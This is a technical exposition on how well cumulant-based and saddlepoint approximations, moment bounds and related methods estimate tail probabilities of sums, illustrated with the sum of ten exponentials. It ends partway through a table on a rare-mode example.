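P(X > z) ≈ Q(z) × exp(κ₃φ(z)He₂(z)/(6Q(z)) + …).

The omitted terms contain κ₄, κ₃² and a small correction to the variance. In simulations with various combinations of skewness and kurtosis, this "log-Edgeworth" formula fits better than the ordinary Edgeworth formula wherever the two disagree, particularly at high masses. It has no parameters fitted to the skewed simulations, but it uses a critical density of 1.42 instead of the theoretical 1.686, which earlier simulations had shown to improve the fit.

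## How far into the tail each approximation reaches

An approximation built from a few cumulants fails somewhere in the tail, and for a sum of n terms the point of failure moves outwards as n grows. Let X be a sum of n independent, identically distributed terms, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its threshold z can lie in one of three ranges:

- Central range: z stays fixed as n grows. P(X > z) tends to Q(z), which is not zero, so a small absolute error is also a small relative error.
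- Moderate deviations: z grows, but more slowly than √n. The probability tends to zero, and a bound on the absolute error no longer says much.
- Large deviations: z grows like √n. The average of the n terms then exceeds its mean by a fixed amount, and the probability falls exponentially in n.

Both thresholds in the test case are large deviations. With n = 10, the threshold 20 is at z = √n and the threshold 30 is at z = 2√n.

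Bounds on the absolute error cover very little of the moderate range. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, notes that the general bound known at the time, of order ln(n)/√n, guarantees a small relative error only for z below about ½√(ln n). For a million terms, this limit is 1.86, which X exceeds about 3% of the time.

### Cramér's theorem

Cramér came to the problem from insurance, where a company needs to know how likely its total claims are to be very large. He assumed that the MGF of a single term is finite on some interval around 0. Write κ₃ and κ₄ for the skewness and excess kurtosis of a single term, not of the sum. His theorem is then

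P(X > z) = Q(z) × exp((z³/√n) × λ(z/√n)) × [1 + error],

λ(y) = κ₃/6 + (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)y/24 + …

The error is of order z ln(n)/√n, and the theorem holds for z growing more slowly than √n/ln(n). Cramér removed both logarithms for terms whose distribution has a continuous part. The modern version, which Liu and colleagues quote from Petrov's 1975 textbook, has neither logarithm even without this condition.

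The series comes from exponential tilting. Let K₁ be the CGF of a single standardised term, let y = z/√n, and let t be the saddlepoint, the solution of K₁′(t) = y. Undoing the tilt gives a factor exp(−nI(y)), where

I(y) = ty − K₁(t)

is called the rate function. A normal variable would have exp(−z²/2) instead, so the correction to the normal tail is exp(z²/2 − nI(y)). To expand I, first solve K₁′(t) = y as a power series:

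t = y − κ₃y²/2 − (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)y³/6 − …

The derivative of I(y) is t, so integrating this series gives

I(y) = y²/2 − κ₃y³/6 − (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)y⁴/24 − …

Multiplying by n and subtracting the result from z²/2 gives the exponent in the theorem. Fang et al. and Liu et al. use the first two terms of that exponent as corrections for dependent sums.

### The range for each number of cumulants

The coefficient of yᵏ in the rate function involves cumulants up to order k and no higher. In the exponent, that term has size n(z/√n)ᵏ = zᵏ/n^((k−2)/2). Someone who knows the cumulants up to order K therefore leaves out a term of size z^(K+1)/n^((K−1)/2). This is small if z is well below

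n^((K−1)/(2(K+1))).

| Cumulants used | Size of first omitted term | z must be well below | For a million terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | z³/n^(1/2) | n^(1/6) | 10 |
| 3 | z⁴/n | n^(1/4) | 32 |
| 4 | z⁵/n^(3/2) | n^(3/10) | 63 |
| 5 | z⁶/n² | n^(1/3) | 100 |
| 6 | z⁷/n^(5/2) | n^(5/14) | 139 |

Each additional cumulant extends the range by a smaller factor than the one before. No fixed number of cumulants extends it to √n, which is 1,000 for a million terms.

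When the terms are symmetric, their odd cumulants vanish, and the normal approximation works further into the tail, for z well below n^(1/4). For a sum of random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the leading correction factor is exp(−z⁴/(12n)), as Liu and colleagues note. With 10,000 random signs and z = 10, the normal approximation is about 9% too high, after the half-step correction for lattices. With 10,000 exponential variables and the same z, it is too low by a factor of 22.

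The rule applies to methods that keep the cumulants inside an exponent or an equivalent transformation. It applies to the truncated saddlepoint method because that method omits κ_(K+1)t^(K+1)/(K+1)! from the exponent and t is close to y. It also applies to the Cornish–Fisher expansion, whose first omitted group of terms changes the normal threshold by about z(z/√n)^(K−1). The relative error in the probability is about z times that change, which is again z^(K+1)/n^((K−1)/2).

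The Edgeworth expansion works only for z well below n^(1/6), because its groups shrink only if z³ is small compared with √n. Including more cumulants reduces the error inside that range but does not extend it. The Gram–Charlier series has the same limit when the summands are skewed, since it expands the same exponential into a polynomial.

### Why more cumulants can make the estimate worse

For a sum of n exponentials, let y = (threshold − n)/n. The exponent has a simple closed form:

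nI(y) = n(y − ln(1 + y)) = n(y²/2 − y³/3 + y⁴/4 − …).

The estimates in the next table are Q(z) times exp(z²/2 − nI(y)), with the series for I cut off after each order in turn. The first column of estimates is for 1,000 exponentials and a threshold of 1,200. This gives z = 6.32, the same as the threshold of 30 in the test case.

| Cumulants used | 1,000 terms, above 1,200 (y = 0.2) | 10 terms, above 20 (y = 1) | 10 terms, above 30 (y = 2) |
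|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ | 7.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 1.828×10⁻⁹ | 2.2×10⁻² | 48 |
| 4 | 1.225×10⁻⁹ | 1.8×10⁻³ | 2×10⁻¹⁶ |
| 5 | 1.306×10⁻⁹ | 1.3×10⁻² | 1.3×10¹² |
| 6 | 1.292×10⁻⁹ | 2.5×10⁻³ | 6×10⁻³⁵ |
| Exact rate function | 1.294×10⁻⁹ | 5.4×10⁻³ | 7.5×10⁻⁶ |
| Exact probability | 1.288×10⁻⁹ | 5.0×10⁻³ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

With 1,000 terms, the normal approximation is too low by a factor of 10, but the series with six cumulants has an error of 0.3%.

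For a sum of ten terms, the threshold 20 is at the edge of the range where the series converges. The terms of the exponent there are 10/2, −10/3, 10/4, ..., which shrink so slowly that it takes more than fifty cumulants to get within 10% of the limit. At 30 the terms are 10 × 2ᵏ/k with alternating signs, so each one is larger than the last and every further cumulant makes the estimate worse. The rate function is well behaved at y = 2, and using it exactly gives an estimate only 5% too high.

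The series diverges because of the rate function's behavior at the other end of the distribution. The sum cannot be negative, so the rate function goes to infinity at the threshold 0, where y = −1. A power series around y = 0 converges equally far in both directions, so this singularity limits convergence to y = 1 on the right. Döring, Jansen and Schubert (2021) work through the same example for a general gamma variable in *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation*.

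As n grows, the truncated saddlepoint method has the same range, but with four cumulants it is off by a factor of only 2.5 at 30, because the series it truncates still converges there. The rule for the range describes how the error behaves as n grows, so it cannot be used to rank these methods at n = 10.

### The Bahadur–Rao formula for large deviations

When z = c√n, the normal approximation gets even the exponent wrong. Cramér showed that the logarithm of the true probability is about 2I(c)/c² times the logarithm of Q(z). For exponentials and a threshold at three times the mean, c is 2 and this ratio is 0.45. The sum of a hundred exponentials with mean 1 exceeds 300 with a probability of roughly exp(−90), while the normal approximation gives roughly exp(−200).

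The full CGF gives the correct exponent, and one more factor gives the probability itself:

P(X > x) ≈ exp(K(t) − tx) / (t√(2πK″(t))), where K′(t) = x.

Cramér derived this leading term in 1938 for summands with a partly continuous distribution. Bahadur and Rao (1960) extended it to other distributions in *On deviations of the sample mean*. Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády (2012), in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities*, give the relative error as order 1/√n in general and 1/n if the summands have a density. If the summands take whole-number values, 1 − exp(−t) replaces the t in the denominator, and the error is again of order 1/n.

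In the test case, the formula puts the probability of a value above 20 at 5.9×10⁻³, which is 17% too high, and the probability of a value above 30 at 7.7×10⁻⁶, which is 8% too high. For at least 80 heads in 100 coin tosses, the lattice version gives 5.66×10⁻¹⁰, which is 1.5% too high. Its estimate for at least 60 heads is 15% too high.

These errors grow towards the mean because the formula replaces the normal tail Q(u), with u = t√K″(t), by φ(u)/u, which is accurate only for large u. For the probability that the sum of ten exponentials exceeds 11, the formula gives 1.2. It suits thresholds at a fixed multiple of √n from the mean, but not the whole range from the mean outwards.

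Keeping Q(u) solves this problem. Durisi and Lancho state a version with a skewness correction and an error term that is uniform from the mean out to a fixed multiple of √n. Fan, Grama and Liu (2012), in *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables*, prove a similar formula, exp(K(t) − tx) × exp(z²/2)Q(z), with explicit constants. The constants are very conservative. For exponentials, the theorem covers z below √n/12 and needs more than 20 million terms to guarantee a relative error below 10% at z = 6.32. The formula's actual error at that z is 5% with ten terms.

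### Conditions on all the cumulants

Many quantities are not sums of independent terms and have no convenient CGF. In place of a formula for K, one can use a bound on every cumulant. The Lithuanian probabilists Rudzkis, Saulis and Statulevičius assumed that a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 satisfies

|κₖ| ≤ (k!)^(1+γ) / Δ^(k−2) for every k ≥ 3,

where γ ≥ 0 and Δ > 0. For a sum of n independent terms, Δ is a constant times √n. The number γ allows the cumulants to grow faster than factorials. From this condition they derived a normal tail with a correction in the exponent, with a small relative error for z well below Δ^(1/(1+2γ)).

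If γ = 0, the MGF is finite near 0 and the range extends almost to √n for a sum. If γ > 0, the MGF may be infinite for all t ≠ 0. Döring and colleagues explain that, in that case, the condition holds for some Δ exactly when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−δx^α) for some δ > 0, where α = 1/(1 + γ). Neither the lognormal distribution nor any distribution with a power-law tail satisfies the condition.

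The condition also gives an upper bound on the tail probability at every z. For γ = 0, the bound has the form exp(−½z²/(1 + z/Δ)). In the test case, the bound on the probability of exceeding 30 is 1.3×10⁻³, about 180 times the exact probability.

With explicit constants, the range is again much smaller than experience suggests. For a sum of n exponentials, Δ = √n, and Döring and colleagues' theorem covers z up to √n/(6√18). This limit is 0.12 for ten terms and 6.32 for 25,920 terms.

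A bound on only the first few cumulants guarantees far less. Döring and colleagues also prove a version in which only the third through (s + 2)-th cumulants must satisfy a factorial bound. It covers z below √s/(3√e), however small those cumulants are. With four cumulants, s = 2 and the range is z < 0.29. Reaching z = 6.32 would require bounds on the first 982 cumulants, and making the error term useful would require many more. The n^(3/10) rule for four cumulants therefore depends on an assumption about all the others.

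Such an assumption can come from knowing how a quantity is computed. Isaev (2025), in *A tail bound for cumulant series for complex functions*, considers a bounded function of n independent inputs. If α limits how strongly the function responds to changes in any one input, alone or together with a few others, then under his conditions the k-th cumulant is at most n(k − 1)!(80α)ᵏ/(50k) in size. This is a factorial bound with γ = 0. He applies the result to the number of triangles in a random graph with n vertices, where each pair is joined with a fixed probability. The standardised cumulants of this count satisfy the factorial condition with Δ proportional to n, so the range of z grows in proportion to the number of vertices, even though the triangles are not independent because they share edges.

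### Moderate deviations under dependence

Liu and colleagues reach the same ranges for dependent sums without bounding all the cumulants. They start from the equation behind Stein's method, E[X·g(X)] = E[g′(X)], which holds for a standard normal variable. For another variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the right side gains a term κₖE[g^(k−1)(X)]/(k − 1)! for each cumulant κₖ with k ≥ 3, where g^(k−1) is the (k − 1)-th derivative of g. They keep these terms up to order K and bound the remainder under both the original distribution and its tilted versions.

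Their approximation uses the truncated CGF, K_m(t) = t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + … + κₘtᵐ/m!. One solves K_m′(t) = z and computes

P(X > z) ≈ exp(K_m(t) − tz + t²/2) × Q(t).

For independent bounded terms, this reproduces the range n^((m−1)/(2(m+1))) for every number m of cumulants. The paper also proves that four cumulants reach n^(3/10) for sums in which each term depends on a limited number of others, as in the independent case. It gives a four-cumulant result for the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every spin interacts with every other, and a three-cumulant result for certain statistics of random permutations.

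The formula treats the tilted distribution as having variance 1, which is reasonable only for moderate deviations. In the test case, using four cumulants, it gives a probability of 5.9×10⁻⁶ of exceeding 30. This is 18% too low, but the error is that small because two errors happen to cancel. With the full K, the same formula gives 2.0×10⁻⁵, almost three times the exact probability.

*Higher order asymptotics for large deviations* (2018) gives expansions with further correction terms for weakly dependent, non-lattice sequences when the threshold grows like √n.

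### When one large term causes the event

A light-tailed sum becomes very large because many of its terms are somewhat larger than usual, but a heavy-tailed sum usually does so because of a single enormous term. Suppose that the terms have mean 0 and variance 1 and that P(Y > s) for a single term Y falls like s^(−p), with p > 2. Far enough out,

P(Y₁ + … + Yₙ > s) ≈ n × P(Y > s).

Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008), in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*, explain that the factor n appears because any one of the n terms can be the large one.

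The sum can reach s through many small contributions, with a probability of about exp(−s²/(2n)), or through one large term, with a probability of about n × s^(−p). The one-term formula takes over near the point where these probabilities are roughly equal, at s = √((p − 2)n ln n), or z = √((p − 2) ln n). *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk* (2026) restates a precise version from Nagaev (1979), *Large Deviations of Sums of Independent Random Variables*, in which the relative error of the one-term formula tends to zero uniformly over all thresholds s ≥ a√(n ln n), for any a above √(p − 2). Nagaev (1981), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of one-sided large deviation probabilities*, proved the formula for any p > 1, including terms with infinite variance, when s grows at least in proportion to n.

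The z at which the changeover comes grows only like √(ln n), much more slowly than any of the powers of n in the rule for light tails. Take the sum of 1,000 terms that follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1. Here p = 5, so the changeover is near z = 4.6. The sum has no skewness and an excess kurtosis of 0.006, so it looks almost exactly normal. At z = 10, which is a threshold of 316 for the sum, the kurtosis-corrected normal tail is 9×10⁻²³. The one-term formula gives 8×10⁻¹⁰, about nine trillion times as much. That is at most about twice the true probability, because when one term exceeds 316, the other 999 have an even chance of adding up to something positive, which leaves the sum above 316.

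The first four cumulants are not enough to estimate the probability of this event. Cutting every term off at ±150 would make the event several orders of magnitude rarer, but would lower the excess kurtosis of a single term only from 6 to about 5.8. The fifth and higher cumulants do not exist, so the estimate has to use the tail of a single term's distribution.

Tails that fall like exp(−x^α), with α between 0 and 1, lie between these extremes. All their cumulants exist, but the MGF is infinite for every positive t. A. V. Nagaev (1969), in *Integral limit theorems taking into account large deviations*, studied sums of such terms. (The other two papers are by S. V. Nagaev.) One large term now costs s^α in the exponent, against s²/(2n) for many small contributions, so it takes over when s is of order n^(1/(2−α)). In terms of z, this is

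n^(α/(2(2−α))).

Döring and colleagues show that this is exactly the scale Δ^(1/(1+2γ)) at which the factorial condition stops working, so no better proof could extend the range. It also limits how many cumulants are worth knowing:

| Tail of a single term | One large term takes over near z of order | Cumulants that reach this far |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−x^(1/2)) | n^(1/6) | 2 |
| exp(−x^(2/3)) | n^(1/4) | 3 |
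| exp(−x^(3/4)) | n^(3/10) | 4 |

For a tail like exp(−√x), the normal approximation already covers the whole range in which cumulants are useful. Beyond that range, the simple formula n × P(Y > s) becomes accurate only at larger s. Denisov and colleagues point out that the formula also requires the tail of a single term to hardly change when the threshold shifts by √n, the typical size of the other terms' sum. For exp(−√x), this requires s to be well above n, whereas one large term becomes the main cause of the event at about n^(2/3). Between these two thresholds, the fluctuations of the other terms still change the event's probability.

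### The methods compared

For methods based on cumulants or on K(t), the table gives the range where the relative error tends to zero as n grows, assuming independent terms with skewness and light tails. With n = 10, both thresholds in the test case are outside all the moderate ranges, so good results there depend on the shape of this particular distribution.

| Method | Required input | Range of z | Above 20 | Above 30 |
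|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Mean, variance | Well below n^(1/6) | 7.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gram–Charlier | Four cumulants | Well below n^(1/6) | 4.8×10⁻³ | 8.3×10⁻⁹ |
| Edgeworth | Four cumulants | Well below n^(1/6) | 5.5×10⁻³ | 4.3×10⁻⁸ |
| Cramér's series | Four cumulants | Well below n^(3/10) | 1.8×10⁻³ | 2×10⁻¹⁶ |
| Cornish–Fisher | Four cumulants | Well below n^(3/10) | 5.05×10⁻³ | 7.8×10⁻⁶ |
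| Truncated saddlepoint | Four cumulants | Well below n^(3/10) | 4.74×10⁻³ | 2.9×10⁻⁶ |
| Bahadur–Rao | Whole function K(t) | Fixed multiples of √n | 5.9×10⁻³ | 7.7×10⁻⁶ |
| Lugannani–Rice | Whole function K(t) | From the mean to fixed multiples of √n | 4.997×10⁻³ | 7.13×10⁻⁶ |
| One large term | Tail of a single term | Above √((p − 2) ln n), for power-law tails only | Does not apply | Does not apply |
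| Exact | | | 4.995×10⁻³ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

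## What a finite list of moments leaves undetermined

The approximations each give a single estimate. One can instead ask which tail probabilities are possible at all if the first few cumulants are exactly right. Four exact cumulants allow a quantity like the sum of ten exponentials to exceed 30 with any probability from 0 to 1.7×10⁻³. The true probability is 7.12×10⁻⁶. (The theory uses moments, but moments and cumulants up to the same order contain the same information.)

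### The sharp bound

Chebyshev posed the problem in 1874 and his student Markov solved it ten years later, according to Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose one knows its moments up to order 2r. These moments fix the orthonormal polynomials p₀, p₁, …, pᵣ, where pₖ has degree k and E[pⱼ(X)pₖ(X)] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. For a normal variable, pₖ is Heₖ/√(k!). In general, the first three are

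p₀(x) = 1, p₁(x) = x, p₂(x) = (x² − κ₃x − 1)/√(κ₄ + 2 − κ₃²),

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the skewness and excess kurtosis. If z is above the largest root of pᵣ, then

P(X ≥ z) ≤ 1/[p₀(z)² + p₁(z)² + … + pᵣ(z)²],

and no smaller bound follows from the same moments.

To prove the bound, let q be a polynomial of degree r that equals 1 at z and keeps growing beyond it. Then q² is at least 1 at and above z and is never negative, so P(X ≥ z) ≤ E[q(X)²]. If q is written as c₀p₀ + … + cᵣpᵣ, then E[q(X)²] = c₀² + … + cᵣ², and the condition q(z) = 1 becomes c₀p₀(z) + … + cᵣpᵣ(z) = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest sum of squares that satisfies this condition is the bound above. The q that attains this minimum has all its roots below z, so it does keep growing beyond z.

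The bound is sharp because a distribution that takes only r + 1 values, z and the r roots of q, has exactly this probability at z. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) restates the classical fact that no distribution with the same moments can put more probability on z.

The extremal distribution reaches z but never exceeds it, so the smallest possible value of P(X > z) is 0. Mixing two distributions with the same moments leaves those moments unchanged, so P(X > z) can take any value between 0 and the bound.

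For quantities confined to an interval, the extremal distribution may also need some probability at the endpoints. *The Chebyshev-Markov Inequalities* (Wang and Haenggi, 2025) gives a recipe for finding this distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its possible values are the roots of a polynomial, and their probabilities come from solving linear equations. With one moment the recipe gives Markov's inequality, and with two it leads to Chebyshev's.

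### The test case

If only the mean and variance are known, the probability of a value at least z standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + z²). This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which Bertsimas and Popescu trace to an exercise in a 1937 textbook and say has been "strangely ignored" since. For the threshold of 30, z² = 40, so the bound is 0.024.

The skewness and kurtosis add the term p₂(z)². In the test case κ₃z is 4 at this threshold, and κ₄ + 2 − κ₃² is 2.2, so

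p₂(z)² = (40 − 4 − 1)²/2.2 = 557.

The bound is therefore 1/(1 + 40 + 557) = 1.67×10⁻³, about 235 times the true probability. The distribution that attains this bound takes the value 7.29 with probability 56.5%, 13.46 with probability 43.4% and 30 with probability 0.17%. It has the same first four cumulants as the sum of ten exponentials.

For the threshold 20, p₂(z)² is 22.3 and the bound is 0.030, six times the true probability of 0.0050. Further cumulants tighten both bounds:

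| Exact cumulants | Largest possible probability of reaching 20 | Largest possible probability of reaching 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.091 | 2.4×10⁻² |
| 4 | 0.030 | 1.7×10⁻³ |
| 6 | 0.026 | 2.5×10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 0.022 | 7.9×10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.019 | 5.1×10⁻⁵ |
| True probability | 0.0050 | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

With ten cumulants, the upper bound at a threshold of 30 is still seven times too high, and the probability could still be zero. At 20, which is closer to the bulk of the distribution, eight cumulants are enough to show that the probability is at least 7×10⁻⁵. Knowing that a sum of waiting times cannot be negative doesn't tighten the bounds, because the extremal distributions in the table already have no negative values.

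Knowing that X is non-negative does matter with three cumulants. If X can take any real value, the skewness doesn't lower the two-cumulant bound, because a distribution can get the required skewness from a tiny probability very far out in either tail. For non-negative quantities, Bertsimas and Popescu derive a closed formula for the upper bound from three moments. In the test case, it gives 0.060 for the threshold 20 and 0.0099 for 30.

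### Finding bounds by optimisation

The proof of the sharp bound is a special case of a general method. If a polynomial g is at least 1 on a set and never negative elsewhere, the probability that X lies in the set is at most E[g(X)], which depends only on the moments up to the degree of g. Minimising E[g(X)] over all such polynomials gives the best bound, provided the moments are not on the boundary of the set of possible moments. A distribution that attains the bound, if one exists, puts all its probability on points where the minimising g equals 1 inside the set or 0 outside it.

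Bertsimas and Popescu turn this search into a semidefinite programme, which computers solve efficiently. A polynomial in one variable is non-negative everywhere exactly when it is a sum of squares of polynomials, so a condition on a single matrix can replace infinitely many inequalities, one for each x.

The method is much harder to apply to several quantities at once. For variables that can take any real values, Bertsimas and Popescu give an efficient algorithm when the means and covariances are known and the event is a union of a moderate number of disjoint convex sets. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard when third or higher moments are included, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist.

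### Sharp tails in absolute terms only

Lindsay and Basak (2000) conclude in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* that a finite list of moments determines the tail much more precisely than the centre. A blog post, *If two random variables X and Y have the same first few moments*, restates their formula. If two distributions share their first 2r moments, their cumulative probabilities at x differ by at most 1/P(x), where P(x) = p₀(x)² + … + pᵣ(x)² is the same polynomial of degree 2r, computed from those moments, as in the sharp bound.

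For a distribution that shares its first four moments with a standard normal, P(x) is (x⁴ + 3)/2, so the bound 1/P(x) on the difference between the two distribution functions is 2/3 at x = 0. *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions* (Portnoy, 2014) corrects the original paper's implication that such bounds are attained. The largest possible difference at 0 is actually 1/3, which occurs when a variable equals 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each.

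Matching the sixth moment as well does not lower the limit of 1/3 on the difference at 0. Portnoy shows that moving a vanishing amount of probability out towards infinity can bring the difference as close to 1/3 as one likes. Even with 60 matched moments, the difference can be 0.11.

In the tail, four matched moments limit the difference at x = 6.32 to 0.0012. That is far smaller than 1/3, but it is still about ten million times the normal tail probability there, 1.27×10⁻¹⁰. Similarly, in the test case, four cumulants put the probability of exceeding the mean between 0.13 and 0.82, a far wider range than at 30. But the largest possible value at the mean is only 1.8 times the true probability, compared with 235 times at 30. Lindsay and Basak's title is therefore right about absolute error but misleading about relative error.

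The relative uncertainty grows without limit as the threshold z increases. With 2r moments, the bound on the tail probability falls only like z^(−2r), while the tail of a sum of exponential random variables falls exponentially.

### When all the moments are known

As the number of moments grows, the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a point for some distributions, including every continuous distribution on a bounded interval. For the latter, *Analytic properties of distributions associated with multi-state Random Number Generators* (2026) proves that the upper and lower bounds converge to the true distribution function uniformly over all thresholds. If the density is also bounded, the gap between the bounds is at most of order 1/n with n moments (Gilboa and Peled, 2014, *A differential version of the Chebyshev-Markov-Stieltjes inequalities*).

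On an unbounded range, even the infinite list of moments may not determine the distribution. A distribution is moment-indeterminate if it shares all its moments with another distribution. Lin (2017) reviews the subject in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, starting from the first examples, which Stieltjes gave in 1894. One of them is the density proportional to exp(−x^(1/4)) for x > 0. Multiplying it by 1 + sin(x^(1/4)) gives a different density with the same moments.

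The best-known case is the lognormal distribution, the distribution of exp(Z) for a standard normal Z. Its density f has the moments exp(k²/2). In 1963 C. C. Heyde showed that every density of the form

f(x) × [1 + ε sin(2π ln x)], with ε between −1 and 1,

has the same ones. To check this, substitute ln x = y + k in the integral of xᵏf(x)sin(2π ln x). The integral becomes exp(k²/2) times the integral of φ(y)sin(2πy), because adding a whole number k inside the sine changes nothing. The integrand is odd, so the integral is zero.

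The lognormal variable exceeds 165 about once in six million draws. Across Heyde's family, the probability of exceeding 165 ranges from 0.35 to 1.65 times the lognormal value, a factor of almost five.

Other distributions with the same moments differ far more. Suppose X takes the value exp(j) with probability proportional to exp(−j²/2) for each integer j. Its kth moment is again exp(k²/2). The probability that X ≥ e⁵ ≈ 148 is 1.5×10⁻⁶, but the probability that X > e⁵ is only 6×10⁻⁹, because the next possible value is e⁶ ≈ 403. Under the lognormal, both events have probability 2.9×10⁻⁷, 5 times smaller than the first figure and 47 times larger than the second.

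### Telling whether the moments suffice

If the MGF is finite around 0, the moments determine the distribution. This covers the sum of ten exponentials and every other distribution whose cumulants sum to a usable K(t) near 0. Carleman's condition is weaker and uses the even moments directly. The moments determine the distribution if

Σ m₂ₖ^(−1/(2k)) = ∞, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The moments of a non-negative variable determine its distribution if they grow slowly enough that the sum of mₖ^(−1/(2k)) is infinite. For the lognormal, the terms are exp(−k/4), whose sum is finite, so the condition fails.

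A failure of Carleman's condition does not prove indeterminacy, but Krein's condition does. A distribution with a positive density f and finite moments is moment-indeterminate if

∫ −ln f(x)/(1 + x²) dx < ∞, over all real x.

For a non-negative variable, f(x²) replaces f(x) and the integral runs over positive x. The condition holds when the density falls slowly enough for the integral to be finite. For a normal density, −ln f(x) grows like x²/2, so the integral is infinite. For a density proportional to exp(−|x|^α) on the whole line, the integral is finite exactly when α is below 1.

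*Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) shows that the moments determine a distribution on the positive half-line with density proportional to exp(−x^α) only if α ≥ 1/2. They therefore determine the distribution with density proportional to exp(−√x), even though it has no saddlepoint for thresholds above its mean.

Simple operations on well-behaved variables can produce a distribution that its moments don't determine. Lin notes that moments determine the distribution of the product of two independent exponential variables, but not of three. Berg (1988), in *The Cube of a Normal Distribution is Indeterminate*, proves that moments don't determine the distribution of the cube or any higher odd power of a normal variable Z. They determine the distribution of |Z|^α only for α up to 4.

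Berg's proof gives explicit alternatives. For the cube, they amount to replacing the density of Z by

φ(z) × [1 + ρ cos(√3z²/2 + π/3)], with ρ between −1 and 1,

and then cubing the variable. This changes the distribution of the cube but none of its moments. Far out, the tail probability oscillates between about half and one and a half times that of Z³. The factor of three between these values does not shrink as the threshold grows. The characteristic function does distinguish the alternatives, and Boukas (2025), in *The Characteristic Function of the Cube of a Gaussian Random Variable*, computes it for the cube itself.

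The cubic in the four-cumulant Cornish–Fisher formula behaves like the cube of a normal variable, whose distribution Berg showed is not determined by its moments. In the test case, the cubic's density falls roughly like exp(−c|x|^(2/3)), which is slow enough to meet Krein's condition for indeterminacy. The formula therefore uses a variable whose moments do not determine its distribution to approximate a sum whose moments do.

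Determinacy also guarantees little when only finitely many moments are known. Lin quotes a 1980 theorem of Klebanov and Mkrtchyan that uses the first n − 1 terms of Carleman's sum to bound the distance between two distributions sharing 2n moments. For the moments of a normal distribution, that bound shrinks only about as fast as ln(n)/n^(1/8), and it limits only the absolute distance.

### What the approximations add to the moments

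An approximation that returns one number has to assume something beyond the moments. Assuming only that the density is smooth narrows the range of possible answers very little. For example, adding independent normal noise with variance 1 to a three-valued variable like the extremal one, with values near 7.6, 13.6 and 32, gives an infinitely differentiable density. With suitable probabilities on the three values, the sum has exactly the four cumulants of the test case, yet it exceeds 30 with probability 9×10⁻⁴, still 127 times the true value.

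Knowing that the quantity is a sum of independent terms helps more, but still doesn't determine the tail probability. Suppose each of ten identically distributed terms equals 0.56, 3.26 or 25, with probabilities of about 83.7%, 16.3% and 0.0014%. Up to rounding, each term has the same first four cumulants as an exponential variable with mean 1. A single term of 25 pushes the sum just above 30, even if the other nine all equal 0.56. The sum therefore exceeds 30 with probability 1.4×10⁻⁴, about 20 times the probability for ten exponential terms. Ruling this out requires information about the tails of the terms, such as their full CGF or a bound on all their cumulants.

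Maximum entropy is a general rule for choosing among densities with the given moments. It selects the density p with the largest entropy, −∫p(x)ln p(x)dx, to add as little information as possible beyond the moments. When only the mean and variance are given, the result is the normal distribution. When the first four moments are given, it is the exponential of a polynomial of degree four, if a maximum exists.

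A maximum-entropy density with given moments does not always exist. If the skewness is zero and the excess kurtosis is positive, adding a tiny probability very far out on both sides of a normal density supplies the required kurtosis and barely lowers the entropy. Moving the added probability farther out brings the entropy arbitrarily close to that of the normal density, but no density with the required kurtosis reaches it.

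The maximum-entropy density exists for the test case's four cumulants. Solving for its coefficients numerically gives a probability of 5.3×10⁻³ above 20, which is 5% too high, and about 1.0×10⁻⁸ above 30, which is about 700 times too low. Although it is the most spread-out density with these cumulants, it doesn't have a heavy tail. It is the exponential of a fourth-degree polynomial, so it must eventually fall like exp(−cx⁴), faster than a normal curve, for its integral to be finite.

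The other methods from four cumulants make different choices:

| Method | Assumption added to the four cumulants |
|---|---|
| Gram–Charlier | The density is a normal density times a polynomial of degree four |
| Edgeworth | The quantity behaves like a sum of many similar, smooth terms, whose higher standardised cumulants shrink at known rates |
| Cornish–Fisher | The quantity is an increasing cubic function of a normal variable |
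| Truncated saddlepoint | The higher cumulants hardly change K(t) between 0 and the saddlepoint, and the tilted distribution is nearly normal |
| Maximum entropy | The density is as spread out as the cumulants allow, as measured by entropy |

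## Rare modes that barely change the low-order cumulants

Some rare events are extreme cases of ordinary variation, while others have a separate cause that seldom occurs, such as a fault in a machine that otherwise runs normally. A separate cause of this kind gives the distribution a small extra hump, or mode, far from the main one. This mode barely changes the low-order cumulants, even when it accounts for almost all of the tail probability.

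### A one-in-a-million mode

Let X = Z + dB, where Z is standard normal and B is an independent switch that equals 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. X is then standard normal except with probability ε, when it is normal around d. The MGF of dB is 1 − ε + ε exp(dt), so

K(t) = t²/2 + ln(1 + ε(exp(dt) − 1)).

For small ε, the logarithm is close to ε(exp(dt) − 1), whose k-th derivative at 0 is εdᵏ. The rare mode therefore adds about εdᵏ to the k-th cumulant.

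With ε = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the mode raises the variance from 1 to 1.0001 and makes κ₃ = 0.001 and κ₄ = 0.01. Its contribution reaches 1 only at the sixth cumulant. The probability that X exceeds 8 is almost exactly ε times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −2, or 9.8×10⁻⁷.

| Method | Input | Estimate above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Two cumulants | 6.2×10⁻¹⁶ |
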